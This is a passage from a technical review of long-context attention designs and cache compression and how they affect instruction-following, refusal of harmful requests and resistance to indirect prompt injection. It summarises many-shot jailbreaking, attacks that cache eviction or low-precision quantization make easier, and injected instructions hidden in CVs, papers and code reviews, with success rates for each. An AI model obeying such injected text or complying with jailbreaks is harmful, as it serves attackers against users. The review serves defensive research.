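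| Translating into that language | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| **After instruction training** | | |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 23.1 | 27.2 |
| Customer service for a shop (τ²-Bench retail) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service for a phone company (τ²-Bench telecom) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |

The two retrieval tests showed no difference between the versions up to 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the sliding-window version scored 6 points worse on one test and 18 points worse on the other. After instruction training, MiniMax found the sliding-window version significantly worse on benchmarks with more than 32,000 tokens of context. On shorter benchmarks, the differences were small and neither version was consistently better.

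The translation test is somewhat closer to rule-following than the retrieval tests, because the model has to apply what it reads to new sentences instead of repeating it. The sliding-window version lost 15 to 18 points on the translation test. However, the sentence to translate makes it obvious that the model needs the reference material, whereas a request may give no hint that a standing rule applies.

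MiniMax explains the result by saying that models learn how to look up distant text early in training, and that later training can hardly change how they do it. If so, the experiment is better evidence about converting a finished model to sliding windows than about sliding windows in general. MiniMax referred readers to other companies' models that use sliding windows, especially to their performance on long inputs.

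### Sparse attention in MiniMax's next model

By June 2026, MiniMax had adopted sparse attention in M3. According to the company's announcement, it matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities" and, at a million tokens, needed a twentieth of the computation per token of the previous generation.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* comes close to a controlled comparison, which most developers skip. It describes three 109-billion-parameter models with the same layout, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. The first used full attention throughout. The second switched to sparse attention after a warm-up of 40 billion tokens. The third used full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens, then converted to sparse attention for the last 400 billion, including the same warm-up.

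| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| Long-input tests (RULER), 8,000 tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens, after more long training | 72.0 | – | 72.1 |
| HELMET, 128,000 tokens, after more long training | 46.5 | – | 45.9 |

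With inputs of 128,000 tokens, each group of heads in the converted model attended to at most 2,048 tokens per step, or 1.6 percent of the input. The model's overall scores were still almost the same as with full attention. It did slightly better at finding planted facts (98.9 against 96.6) and slightly worse at ranking and using retrieved documents (32.5 against 34.6).

This result is much better than that of the sliding-window layers, and one likely reason is that an indexer selects by content. When MiniMax trained a smaller model to read only the first block and the most recent tokens, with the same budget, it predicted the text of agent tasks less well than the model with an indexer. How the indexer is trained also matters. In early experiments, an indexer that learned only from the model's general training signal did poorly at long-input retrieval. Retrieval improved when the indexer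 learned to imitate the model's attention, and improved again after the warm-up with full attention.

This result may not apply to standing rules, for several reasons. The matched scores stop at 128,000 tokens, although M3 accepts a million. The test models have less than half of M2's 230 billion parameters, and MiniMax found with Text-01 that a weakness can appear only at a larger scale. The paper also reports a remaining gap in long-input retrieval and proposes to close it with longer sparse training, a bigger selection budget or a better indexer.

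The equal scores on short benchmarks are weak evidence that the indexer selects the right tokens. A prompt of fewer than 2,048 tokens fits entirely within the budget, so the indexer leaves nothing out and the sparse model reads the same tokens as the full-attention model. An equal score on a maths exam question does show that sparse training did not damage the model's general ability.

The paper includes τ²-Bench, where an agent has to follow a company's policy, but reports only perplexity for it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts recorded text, and lower is better. The full-attention model scored 1.155, the model with sparse attention from the start 1.148, and the converted model 1.150.

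Perplexity averages over every token, so it would hardly change if a model started to break a rule. Suppose a recorded session has 10,000 tokens and the rule matters at one of them, where the agent either asks for confirmation or deletes a file. If a model's probability of asking drops from 90 to 10 percent, its perplexity over the session rises from 1.15500 to 1.15525. The difference between MiniMax's sparse and full-attention models is at least 20 times as large, with lower perplexity for the sparse models. A model's perplexity could therefore improve even if it had started to ignore the rule.

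### DeepSeek's before-and-after comparisons

DeepSeek converted a finished model, V3.1-Terminus, to sparse attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the converted model, first released as V3.2-Exp, performs similarly to the original on short and long inputs. The converted model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, and did better on several measures in Fiction.liveBench, which uses long stories. These gains may come from the additional training, since sparse attention was not meant to improve the model.

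DeepSeek also compared the two models' ratings in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Both models had the same kind of instruction training, and their ratings in November 2025 were close. People probably notice when a chatbot ignores their instructions, so the ratings are indirect evidence of how well the models follow them. But V3.2-Exp attends to up to 2,048 tokens at each step, so it skips nothing in a chat shorter than that. Voters would have seen the effect of a skipped instruction only if their conversations were longer.

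Those comparisons don't include a separate score for instruction-following. Testing the final V3.2 model wouldn't isolate the effect of the new attention either, because DeepSeek also gave it new training on 85,000 agent prompts, partly to improve instruction-following. If V3.2 follows instructions more reliably than V3.1-Terminus, that training is a more likely cause than the attention.

V4, which both merges and selects tokens, has no full-attention counterpart. *DeepSeek-V4* compares its untuned models with V3.2, which already uses sparse attention. On LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long texts, V3.2 scored 40.2, V4-Flash 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5. V4-Flash did better than V3.2 with less than half as many parameters, but DeepSeek had also changed the training data, putting more emphasis on long documents.

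On MRCR, a retrieval test, V4's accuracy was stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined. Merging, the indexer's fixed budget or input length alone could each explain the decline, and there is no full-attention version of V4 to help rule any of them out.

At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5 on MRCR, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3 and behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9. DeepSeek's evidence on instruction-following also comes from comparisons with Google's and Anthropic's models. In Chinese creative writing, V4-Pro followed instructions better than Gemini 3.1 Pro in 60 percent of cases. On the hardest writing prompts, which have complex constraints or several turns, Claude Opus 4.5 beat V4-Pro in 52.0 percent of comparisons and lost in 45.9 percent. In office tasks, human graders found that V4-Pro occasionally overlooked formatting requirements and followed instructions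 slightly less well than Opus 4.6.

A model would be expected to overlook formatting if its attention had missed a rule. However, Gamage saw the same failure in models that stored every token, and an office assignment may be too short for the indexer to leave out much of it.

### Linear attention in Kimi K3

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, made a bigger change than V3.2 did. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), its predecessor used full attention in every layer, and K3 replaced most of those layers with linear ones. K3 also dropped explicit position encoding, so comparing the two generations would test at least two changes at once. K3's own report gives benchmark scores at up to a million tokens but doesn't measure how the attention behaves at that length, so a good score could mean either that the linear layers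 preserved the information or that the remaining full-attention layers retrieved it.

Those remaining layers contain a gate, a learned function that can reduce a layer's output. In an earlier model, such a gate cut the share of attention that went to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. That attention may be why trained indexers tend to select the beginning of the input. If so, an indexer may be less likely to select the start of a system prompt in designs that also use a gate. This is speculation, and K3 has no indexer in its linear layers.

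### What retrieval scores leave out

None of these developers' comparisons measures whether a model still obeys its system prompt deep into a long input. Most of the long-input scores measure retrieval, which cannot show whether a model follows instructions. A retrieval question names what the model should look for, so the indexer can find the relevant text more easily than it can find a standing rule. Zhu and Yuan's test also showed that models often break rules they can still state.

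Only MiniMax's sliding-window experiment has matched scores that come closer to measuring whether models lose instructions. The version with sliding-window layers scored 4.1 points higher on IFBench, which tests whether replies meet precise requirements, such as a given format or wording. But the prompts are short, so an instruction is never far from the reply.

τ²-Bench is more like a real deployment. The agent reads a company's policy, talks to a simulated customer and changes records with tools. Here the sliding-window version did 5.2 points better in the shop and 11.5 points worse at the phone company. The scores count completed tasks, and an agent can fail because it broke the policy, planned badly or misunderstood the customer. A drop of 11.5 points could mean that the model lost track of the policy, but it could just as well come from the weaker multi-hop reasoning that MiniMax found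 in the same models.

### Why comparing released models is not enough

Testing released models with different attention designs on the same rules does not reliably fill this gap, because the models can differ in other ways too. In Gamage's debugging sessions, Qwen 3.5, which mostly uses linear attention, broke the ban on bullet points in most of its late summaries, while Gemma 4 almost never did. However, Qwen already broke it often at turn 5, when the context was still short. The two models' differences in size, data or instruction training could explain why Qwen used bullet points more.

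Reasoning before answering can change a model's score more than switching to a different attention design does. On MRCR at a million tokens, V4-Flash scored 37.5 when it answered directly and 76.9 when it reasoned first, with the same weights and attention design. An experimenter who compared a sparse model that answers directly with a full-attention model that reasons could mistake the effect of reasoning for a large effect of sparse attention.

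Two papers draw opposite conclusions from the observation that open-weight models have fallen further behind the best closed ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* partly blamed full attention, because the compute it needs on long inputs held back training and deployment. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) suggests that sparse attention is part of the cause. It estimates the lag at roughly six months and says the gap began to widen when open-weight developers moved to sparse attention. But DeepSeek described a widening gap in December 2025, when it still presented full attention as the norm among open models. Closed developers also don't generally publish their attention designs, so outsiders can't check whether the leading models use full attention.

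### How to run the missing test

MiniMax has three 109-billion-parameter models that differ in little besides attention, which is most of what a proper test needs. If all three received the same instruction training, an experimenter could place one standing rule at several depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and then make a request that the rule applies to. Detecting a drop in adherence from 90 to 85 percent with reasonable confidence would take about 700 runs per model in each condition, a small expense compared with training the models.

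The experimenter should also record whether the indexer had selected the rule's block when the model chose its action. If the model breaks the rule, Ren's method could establish the cause by running the model again with that block forced into the selection. If the model now follows the rule, the indexer's selection caused the failure. If it still breaks the rule, the rule was available and the model failed to act on it, as models with full attention sometimes do. The three cards would also work here, with a rule on one, the opposite rule on another and filler on the third.

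Researchers without a matched pair can run a simpler test by raising the selection budget of an open-weight sparse model. V3.2, for example, could read 8,192 or 32,768 tokens per step instead of 2,048, with the same weights and prompt. Better adherence with a larger budget would suggest that the standard budget had left out the instruction or something it depends on. If adherence stayed the same or got worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because V3.2 learned to work with the smaller budget in training.

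## Experiments on refusing harmful requests in long or compressed contexts

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests without being instructed to, by adjusting the models' weights, the numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Unlike an instruction such as "do not delete anything until I confirm", a refusal rule learned in training doesn't have to appear in the context, so eviction can't delete it and a summary can't omit it.

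Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, show that refusal can depend very little on the prompt. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after about 2,000 tokens of filler, without a system prompt. As measured by a trained classifier, the model refused 99.5 percent of the requests with the full cache and 97.5 percent after they evicted 70 percent of it.

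Compression can still affect refusal, because the model has to detect from the context that a request is harmful. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many models depends on a single direction in the model's internal vectors, and that the models stopped refusing when this direction was removed. Compression could have a similar effect if it disturbs the vectors.

Developers also put safety instructions in system prompts, and compression can remove them like any other text. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that such instructions improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests on claude.ai.

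### Many-shot jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied a jailbreak made possible by long context windows, in which the prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. Its success rate was still rising at about 70,000 tokens, the longest prompt length they tried.

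The results followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful response})] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, and the left side shrinks as the harmful response becomes more likely. $C$ is larger if the model is unlikely to give the harmful response after only a few examples, $\alpha$ measures how fast the model learns the pattern as examples are added, and $K$ is the value the curve approaches as $n$ grows.

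The models improved at harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, according to the same kind of law. Anil's group therefore suspect that the attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. If so, developers may not be able to remove the weakness without making models worse at learning from examples. Larger models learned faster from examples and were also easier to attack. In-context learning may also have contributed to Gamage's results, because the models could imitate the bullet points in their own earlier replies.

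Further training raised $C$ but hardly changed $\alpha$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $K$ is zero, doubling $C$ only quadruples the number of examples the attacker needs. Anthropic wrote in its summary, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

Changing the prompt worked better in one case. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded 61 percent of the time on requests involving deception. Adding examples of refusals at the start lowered this to 54 percent, and adding warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2 percent.

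### Separating length from content

Anil's experiments increased the number of examples and the length of the prompt together. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied them separately, testing Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 50 requests that models refused when the prompt was short.

For a given length, the number of examples and their topic made little difference. Harmless questions and answers weakened refusals about as much as harmful ones did, and more in the Llama models. Meaningless filler also weakened refusals. Kim's group concluded that length matters most.

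Most of the prompts also included an instruction that pushed the model towards compliance. When the researchers replaced it with a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, although attack success still rose near the maximum length. With the malicious instructions, attack success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum. Diluted attention alone would make attack success change steadily with length, so something else must also be involved.

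Kim's group also disagree with Anil's about the effect of varying the examples. Anil's group found that varied examples weakened refusals on another topic, but examples from one narrow topic did not. Kim's group suggest that the difference may come from the data, because they took their examples from public datasets and Anil's group generated new ones.

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested conditions closer to ordinary use by pairing 1,543 web texts, averaging 5,424 words, with instructions that could lead to a harmful response, such as a risky request to summarise or rewrite the text. Each of 16 models responded to each pair twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after, and passed only if both responses were safe. The models also received the instructions alone for comparison.

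The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, is the square of the first column. It is the pass rate we would expect if the text had no effect and the two responses were independent.

| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Safe in both positions with the text | Expected if the text had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
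| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 12.3% | 15.7% |

The stricter scoring could explain most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral-7B, but not the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison is also flawed because a model asked to rewrite a text it never received has little opportunity to produce anything harmful. The drop therefore reflects both the longer input and the model having the text to rewrite.

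The group's separate analysis of relevance and length is therefore more useful. In it, texts related to the request made unsafe responses more likely, and longer inputs increased the risk further. This is consistent with the finding that meaningless filler can weaken refusals, since relevant text may weaken them more.

### Newer models

Many-shot attacks may no longer work on the leading models. He and Li (2026), in *For Research Purpose Only*, write that existing long-context attacks may be ineffective against these models, but that a context closely related to the harmful request still increases the risk. This agrees with Lu's finding about relevance.

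In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns. Tests with several turns don't isolate the effect of length, because the user can also change the request or apply pressure along the way.

*When Refusals Fail* (2025) isolates length better by adding between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks for agents. With the same amount of padding, some models refused more often and others less often. Models with context windows of 1 to 2 million tokens lost more than half of their performance at 100,000 tokens, on both harmless and harmful tasks. An agent with a long context can therefore be less dangerous simply because it can no longer finish the task.

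*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests 15 models in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, with harmful goals that the final question never states. It counts every response that does not fulfil the goal as safe, whether the model refused or failed to work out the goal, which makes its safety scores hard to interpret.

### When eviction helps an attacker

In *AnchorKV* (2026), Ni and Lao compared Llama-3.1-8B using its full cache with the same model using FastKV, an eviction method that processes the whole prompt up to a chosen layer and passes only some of the tokens to later layers. They kept 25 percent of the tokens (a compression ratio of 0.75) and used a second model to write the attacks.

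FastKV raised the attack success rate from 0.440 to 0.506 when the attacking model was another copy of Llama, and from 0.299 to 0.632 when it was Mistral-NeMo. These are averages over ten random seeds. In the Mistral-NeMo test, the scores with and without compression barely overlapped.

Ni and Lao suggest that the attacker's text attracts attention, so FastKV keeps that text and drops parts of the harmful request. The later layers then receive too little of the request to trigger a refusal.

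RobustKV, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the same pattern as a defence. As Ni and Lao describe it, an attack can get past a model's safeguards only if its own text draws more attention than the harmful request. The request's tokens then rank low, and RobustKV evicts the lowest-ranked tokens, typically 20 percent of the total, in every attention head. This suppresses the request in the cache, so the model can't act on it.

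Both results can hold because a jailbreak works only if the model does not refuse and still has enough information about the request to answer it. If eviction removes the request thoroughly, the model cannot answer it. If eviction removes only some of the request, or removes it late, the model may still have information about the topic while the signal for refusal weakens. FastKV lets the early layers process every token, so the tokens that remain can carry traces of the request, as they did for the secret code in DeLise and Cromelin's test. This explanation is plausible, but neither result tests it directly.

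An attacker who knows about RobustKV can write text that directs more attention to the harmful request, though that may make the model more likely to refuse. Ni and Lao point out that RobustKV reports no memory savings, so it is unclear whether it would still protect the model under the heavy compression that developers use to save memory.

### Which attacks eviction stops

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, found both effects in one set of experiments. They tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on 50 harmful requests, using several kinds of attack. They compared SnapKV with CAM, which adds the content of the entries it removes to entries it keeps.

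| Attack, method and model | Full cache | Smallest cache | Largest compressed cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-optimised text, SnapKV, Llama-2 | 54% | 16% (32 entries) | 32% (128 entries) |
| Disguised request, SnapKV, Mistral | 90% | 30% (32 entries) | 82% (256 entries) |
| Disguised request, SnapKV, Qwen2.5 | 78% | 24% (32 entries) | 74% (256 entries) |
| Harmful examples, SnapKV, Llama-2 | 0% | 0% (128 entries) | 0% (512 entries) |
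| Harmful examples, CAM, Llama-2 | 0% | 20% (128 entries) | 34% (512 entries) |

Ma's group explain the first three rows as RobustKV does: the attack draws attention away from the harmful request, and SnapKV then evicts the request. For the computer-optimised text, they add that the attacker tuned it on a model with a full cache, so it may fail on a model with a compressed one. If so, an attacker who tuned the text with compression switched on might regain some of the lost success rate.

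With the disguised requests, most of the protection disappeared once the cache had 256 entries. A cache of 32 entries holds only a sentence or two, and an attack counted as successful only if a judge model gave the response the highest possible score. Some of the apparent protection may therefore have arisen because the model could no longer write a complete answer to anything.

The last row shows the opposite effect, which is larger with the bigger cache. Llama-2 refused every request with harmful examples in the prompt until CAM merged its cache entries. Merging in the first layer alone raised attack success to 6 percent, and merging in the first two layers raised it to 34 percent. In the merged runs, the vectors for harmful requests moved away from the refusal direction and became hard to distinguish from those for harmless prompts. When Ma's group limited how often each attention head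 could merge entries, attack success returned to zero.

But CAM damaged much more than refusal. With 1,024 cache entries, Llama-2's score on questions about research papers fell from 20.2 to 0.9, while the modified version scored 18.9. The attack succeeded in a model that had lost most of its ability to use a long input. CAM hardly changed the results for Mistral and Qwen2.5. None of these models had learned to work with merged entries, so the result is weak evidence about DeepSeek-V4, which learns to merge in training.

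### A repair that fits the other explanation

Ni and Lao also built a fix called AnchorKV. It compares each token's key with a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and makes FastKV more likely to drop tokens that look harmful. In a test with a single random seed, attack success fell from 0.68 to 0.13. The average score on ordinary long-input tasks fell from 47.6 to 46.6.

The repair's success is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the original problem. If the model complied because FastKV had dropped evidence of harm, dropping more of that evidence should have made it more likely to comply. The result fits RobustKV's account better, in which the attack fails because the request has been dropped.

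The paper's settings are also puzzling. By default, AnchorKV exempts the 30 percent of tokens with the highest attention scores from its penalty. When FastKV keeps only 25 percent of the tokens, it always includes the most recent ones, and the rest all come from the exempt group. The penalty then can't affect which tokens FastKV keeps, so Ni and Lao must have changed at least one of these settings to get their result.

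At the strongest penalty, attack success rose to 0.78, higher than without the repair. Ni and Lao attribute this to the loss of text the model needs to understand the prompt, which makes it fall back on generic responses. Whether such responses count as harmful depends on how a study scores them.

### Lower precision with nothing deleted

Quantization stores each number in the cache with fewer bits, which makes the entries less exact but deletes none of them. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested its effect on refusal in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the share of requests that a model refused at the normal 16 bits but complied with at lower precision.

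| Model | Bits per number | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2 | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2 | 98.4% |

Refusals began to collapse at 6 bits in Qwen2.5-7B but only at 2 bits in Gemma-2-9B, so no low setting was safe for every model. Larger models tended to withstand more compression, but refusals in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen still collapsed at 2 bits.

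The collapse may come from how quantization rounds numbers. With 4 bits, it divides a range into 15 equal steps. Suppose the values at one position in the key vectors span a range of 60, and those at another, which the model uses to recognise harm, span a range of 4. If both positions share one scale, each step is 4 wide, and the second position's values all round to one or two levels. If the second position has its own scale, its steps are about 0.27 wide and most of the information is kept.

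In some models, using a separate scale for each position or small group of positions restored most refusals. In others, the positions that mattered for refusal already had wide ranges, so separate scales could not help. For those models, the researchers kept the most important layers at full precision. With the right repair for each model, they recovered up to 97 percent of the lost refusals.

Mistral-7B is the clearest case of compression damaging refusal specifically. At 4 bits, it lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the problem. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits. A model in that state can barely predict text, so its lost refusals more likely reflect a general breakdown.

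Very low precision can also make models refuse more safe requests. At 2 bits, Yi-9B lost much of its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. It complied with 54.9 percent of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and its refusal rate on safe requests rose from 2.0 to 85.2 percent.

Standard serving software already offers quantization. In vLLM, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3 percent of its refusals with one 8-bit format and 7.1 percent with a more precise one. Quantization could therefore weaken refusals even if a developer never evicts a token. A developer who uses both methods would have to test them separately to find the cause of a failure.

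### When the measure decides the result

Two of these studies reach opposite conclusions about Qwen2.5-7B with a 4-bit cache. Ma and colleagues described the model as highly resilient, finding that attack success fell from 92 to 6 percent for requests written in a simple cipher. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou found that the model lost nine in ten refusals.

Differences in their quantization methods and prompts could explain this, but both numbers could also result from the model producing nonsense. Nonsense is neither a refusal nor a fully harmful answer, so it can count as a lost refusal on the second measure and a failed attack on the first. Testing harmless requests at the same setting would show whether the model still worked.

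Many studies use a simpler measure of refusal, searching each response for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". Chen and Zhou's group compared this keyword method with a classifier on the same responses. They put safety instructions at the start, then about 2,000 tokens of filler, then the harmful request. Their eviction policy kept the first four tokens and the last 30 percent of the cache, so it deleted most of the instructions but kept the request. The table gives the share of requests that each method counted as refused.

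| Test | Keywords, full cache | Keywords, 30% kept | Classifier, full cache | Classifier, 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.0% | 80.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with SnapKV | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit weights | 98.0% | 96.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit weights | 96.0% | 39.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, official HarmBench requests | 91.0% | 86.5% | 97.0% | 92.5% |

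In the first row, the keyword method measured a drop of 17.5 percentage points, but the classifier did not. A person read 56 responses on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most of these were soft refusals, in which the model gave no help but used none of the listed phrases. The model's score on a small set of maths questions stayed at 50 percent, so it had not broken down in general.

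The keyword score fell by 20 points even without a system prompt, so lost safety instructions cannot be the main reason for the change in wording. Keeping the first 64 tokens instead of four raised the score from 80.5 to 87.5 percent, and keeping 128 brought no further improvement. Without filler, the score did not drop. The early part of a long prompt seems to affect how the model phrases a refusal, even when that text is unrelated to safety.

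These results cast doubt on the size of the increase that Ni and Lao reported, from 0.299 to 0.632, because they used keywords to measure attack success. In Llama-3.2-3B, the keyword method would have shown a larger increase, from 4 to 61 percent, while the classifier found no successful attacks. However, FastKV chooses tokens by attention, as SnapKV does, and the keyword score did not change with SnapKV. Ni and Lao's prompts were also designed to defeat refusals, unlike the plain requests in this test. Scoring their saved responses with a classifier would show how much of the increase was real.

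Refusals of the official HarmBench requests, a standard test set, fell slightly by both methods. The refusal rate measured by the classifier fell from 97.0 to 92.5 percent, a difference that chance would produce about 3.5 percent of the time. Because the paper makes several comparisons, one such result is weak evidence, but Chen and Zhou's group cannot rule out that eviction reduces refusals.

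## Experiments on instructions hidden in long documents

Injected instructions come from attackers outside the conversation, unlike the harmful requests in the previous section, which came from users. A long input may weaken the effect of the attacker's text, the defences against it, or both.

### Obeying an instruction and noticing it

A detector, which checks the document first, may miss an injected instruction, and the answering model, which does the user's task, may follow it. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured these failures separately, counting how often detectors flagged a document, how often a removal method deleted the instruction, and how often the answering model did what the attacker wanted.

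*PromptArmor* (2025) reports that a model vulnerable to injected instructions can still find and remove them when asked to. Attacks on an agent built on GPT-4.1 succeeded 55 percent of the time without this check and less than 1 percent of the time with it.

Suppose compression deletes an instruction that an attacker hid in a CV. If the answering model reads the compressed text, it can hardly obey the instruction, so the user is safer. But if only the detector reads the compressed text, it marks the CV as clean, and the answering model then reads the full version with the instruction in it. Even if both read the compressed text, the instruction is still in the original file, and another program may later read that file in full.

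*INFUSE* (2026) ran 41,824 attacks on agents built on 19 models. The agents rarely refused an injected instruction explicitly, so the attack success rate alone cannot show how often they noticed one.

### A defence that worked on short texts

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The models reviewed research papers, screened CVs, reviewed code changes and summarised email threads. In these tasks, an attacker wanted a high score for the paper, a place on the shortlist, approval of the code, or a link in the summary.

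The most effective hand-written attack impersonated someone in authority. Without a defence, it succeeded in 68 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the task. Some of these successes would have happened anyway, since GPT-4o approved 27 percent of the code changes with no attack. The newer GPT-5.6 gave the attacker's preferred result in 61 percent of cases on average, compared with 8 percent without an attack.

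The group also tested MetaSecAlign 8B, a Llama model that its developers fine-tuned to ignore instructions in documents. On three benchmarks with short inputs, attacks succeeded at most 1 percent of the time. On the long documents, they succeeded every time in paper review and CV screening, 71 percent of the time in code review and 40 percent in email.

These benchmarks differ in task as well as length, and probably also in the attack used. The paper reports using the same attack on all of them, but its figures for the long documents match the averages from its test of the authority attack, which is stronger.

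A smaller experiment on paper review deals with this problem. Liu and colleagues varied how much of the paper the model read, but kept the paper, model and attack the same. Their only change to the task was to ask for a judgment based on the sections supplied. PromptLocate, the other defence in the table, tries to find and delete the injected text.

| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
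|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

Adding harmless text made both defences fail more often, while the undefended model was already so vulnerable that it could not get much worse. The last row may contain an error, because all its values equal the averages over the four tasks. Elsewhere the paper gives 56 percent for PromptLocate and 100 percent for MetaSecAlign on full papers. With those values, the effect of length would be even larger.

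Long documents defeat this kind of defence in some tasks but not others. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta-SecAlign with a different attack on inputs of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. The attack succeeded in 56 and 58 percent of cases on two document question-answering datasets, but never on two summarization datasets.

The injection's position affected attack success in some tasks. In code review without a defence, attack success rose from 53 percent with the injection in the first line to 85 percent in the middle and 87 percent in the last line. In CV screening, it was 100 percent at every position. The models obeyed instructions in the middle about as often as those at the end, so neither attackers nor defenders can count on models handling instructions in the middle less well, as Liu, Lin and colleagues found for facts.

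### The same questions in short and long documents

In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) built a larger paired test called LC-Inj-SQuAD. They started from short passages, each with a question and an injected instruction. A model then expanded the text before and after the sentence containing the answer, without revealing the answer. This produced 694 pairs, with long versions averaging 4,032 words and short versions of roughly 100 to 300 words.

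The table gives the average attack success rate over five kinds of attack. The warning, placed before the document, tells the model not to follow instructions in the document. In the last two columns, the prompt repeats the user's question after the document.

| Model | No defence, short | Long | Warning, short | Long | Question repeated, short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.2% | 87.4% | 89.8% | 85.5% | 61.6% | 52.2% |
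| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5% | 75.5% | 43.1% | 81.4% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.5% | 73.5% | 70.5% | 71.4% | 32.6% | 27.7% |

Without a defence, document length made little difference to attack success. The warning helped Llama-3.1-70B in short documents but stopped working in long ones, and it hardly helped the other two models at either length. A second, differently worded warning gave the same pattern, with attack success on Llama-3.1-70B rising from 51.1 percent in short documents to 80.4 percent in long ones. Phan and colleagues attribute the rise to dilution of the warning, but the rise depends on the model.

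The attention formula suggests why longer inputs might not much change how often a model obeys the injected instruction. That instruction and the user's request compete for attention, and filler reduces both their shares in the same proportion. If each has 40 tokens and a lead of 5, each gets 27 percent of the attention among 10,000 filler tokens and 5.3 percent among 100,000. A warning at the start could still lose influence relative to the injected instruction if the model gives more weight to later text, which would also explain why repeating the question at the end worked at both lengths.

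That advantage disappeared against a more careful attacker. Phan's group wrote injections that matched the document's topic and placed one at each end. When the prompt repeated the question, the injections succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B in 16.3 percent of the short documents and 39.8 percent of the long ones.

The paired test also includes a trained detector that reduced attack success to zero at both lengths. But the detector deleted evidence along with the attacks, so when injections were disguised as part of a conversation, the models answered only 20 to 26 percent of the questions about long documents correctly.

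### Detectors miss more as documents grow

*LongGuard*, whose attention measurements appeared earlier, also measured how often guardrail models classify text correctly. The researchers placed safe or unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 guardrails, the share of unsafe passages flagged fell by 50.1 percentage points on average, while the share of safe passages recognised as safe fell by only 1.3 points.

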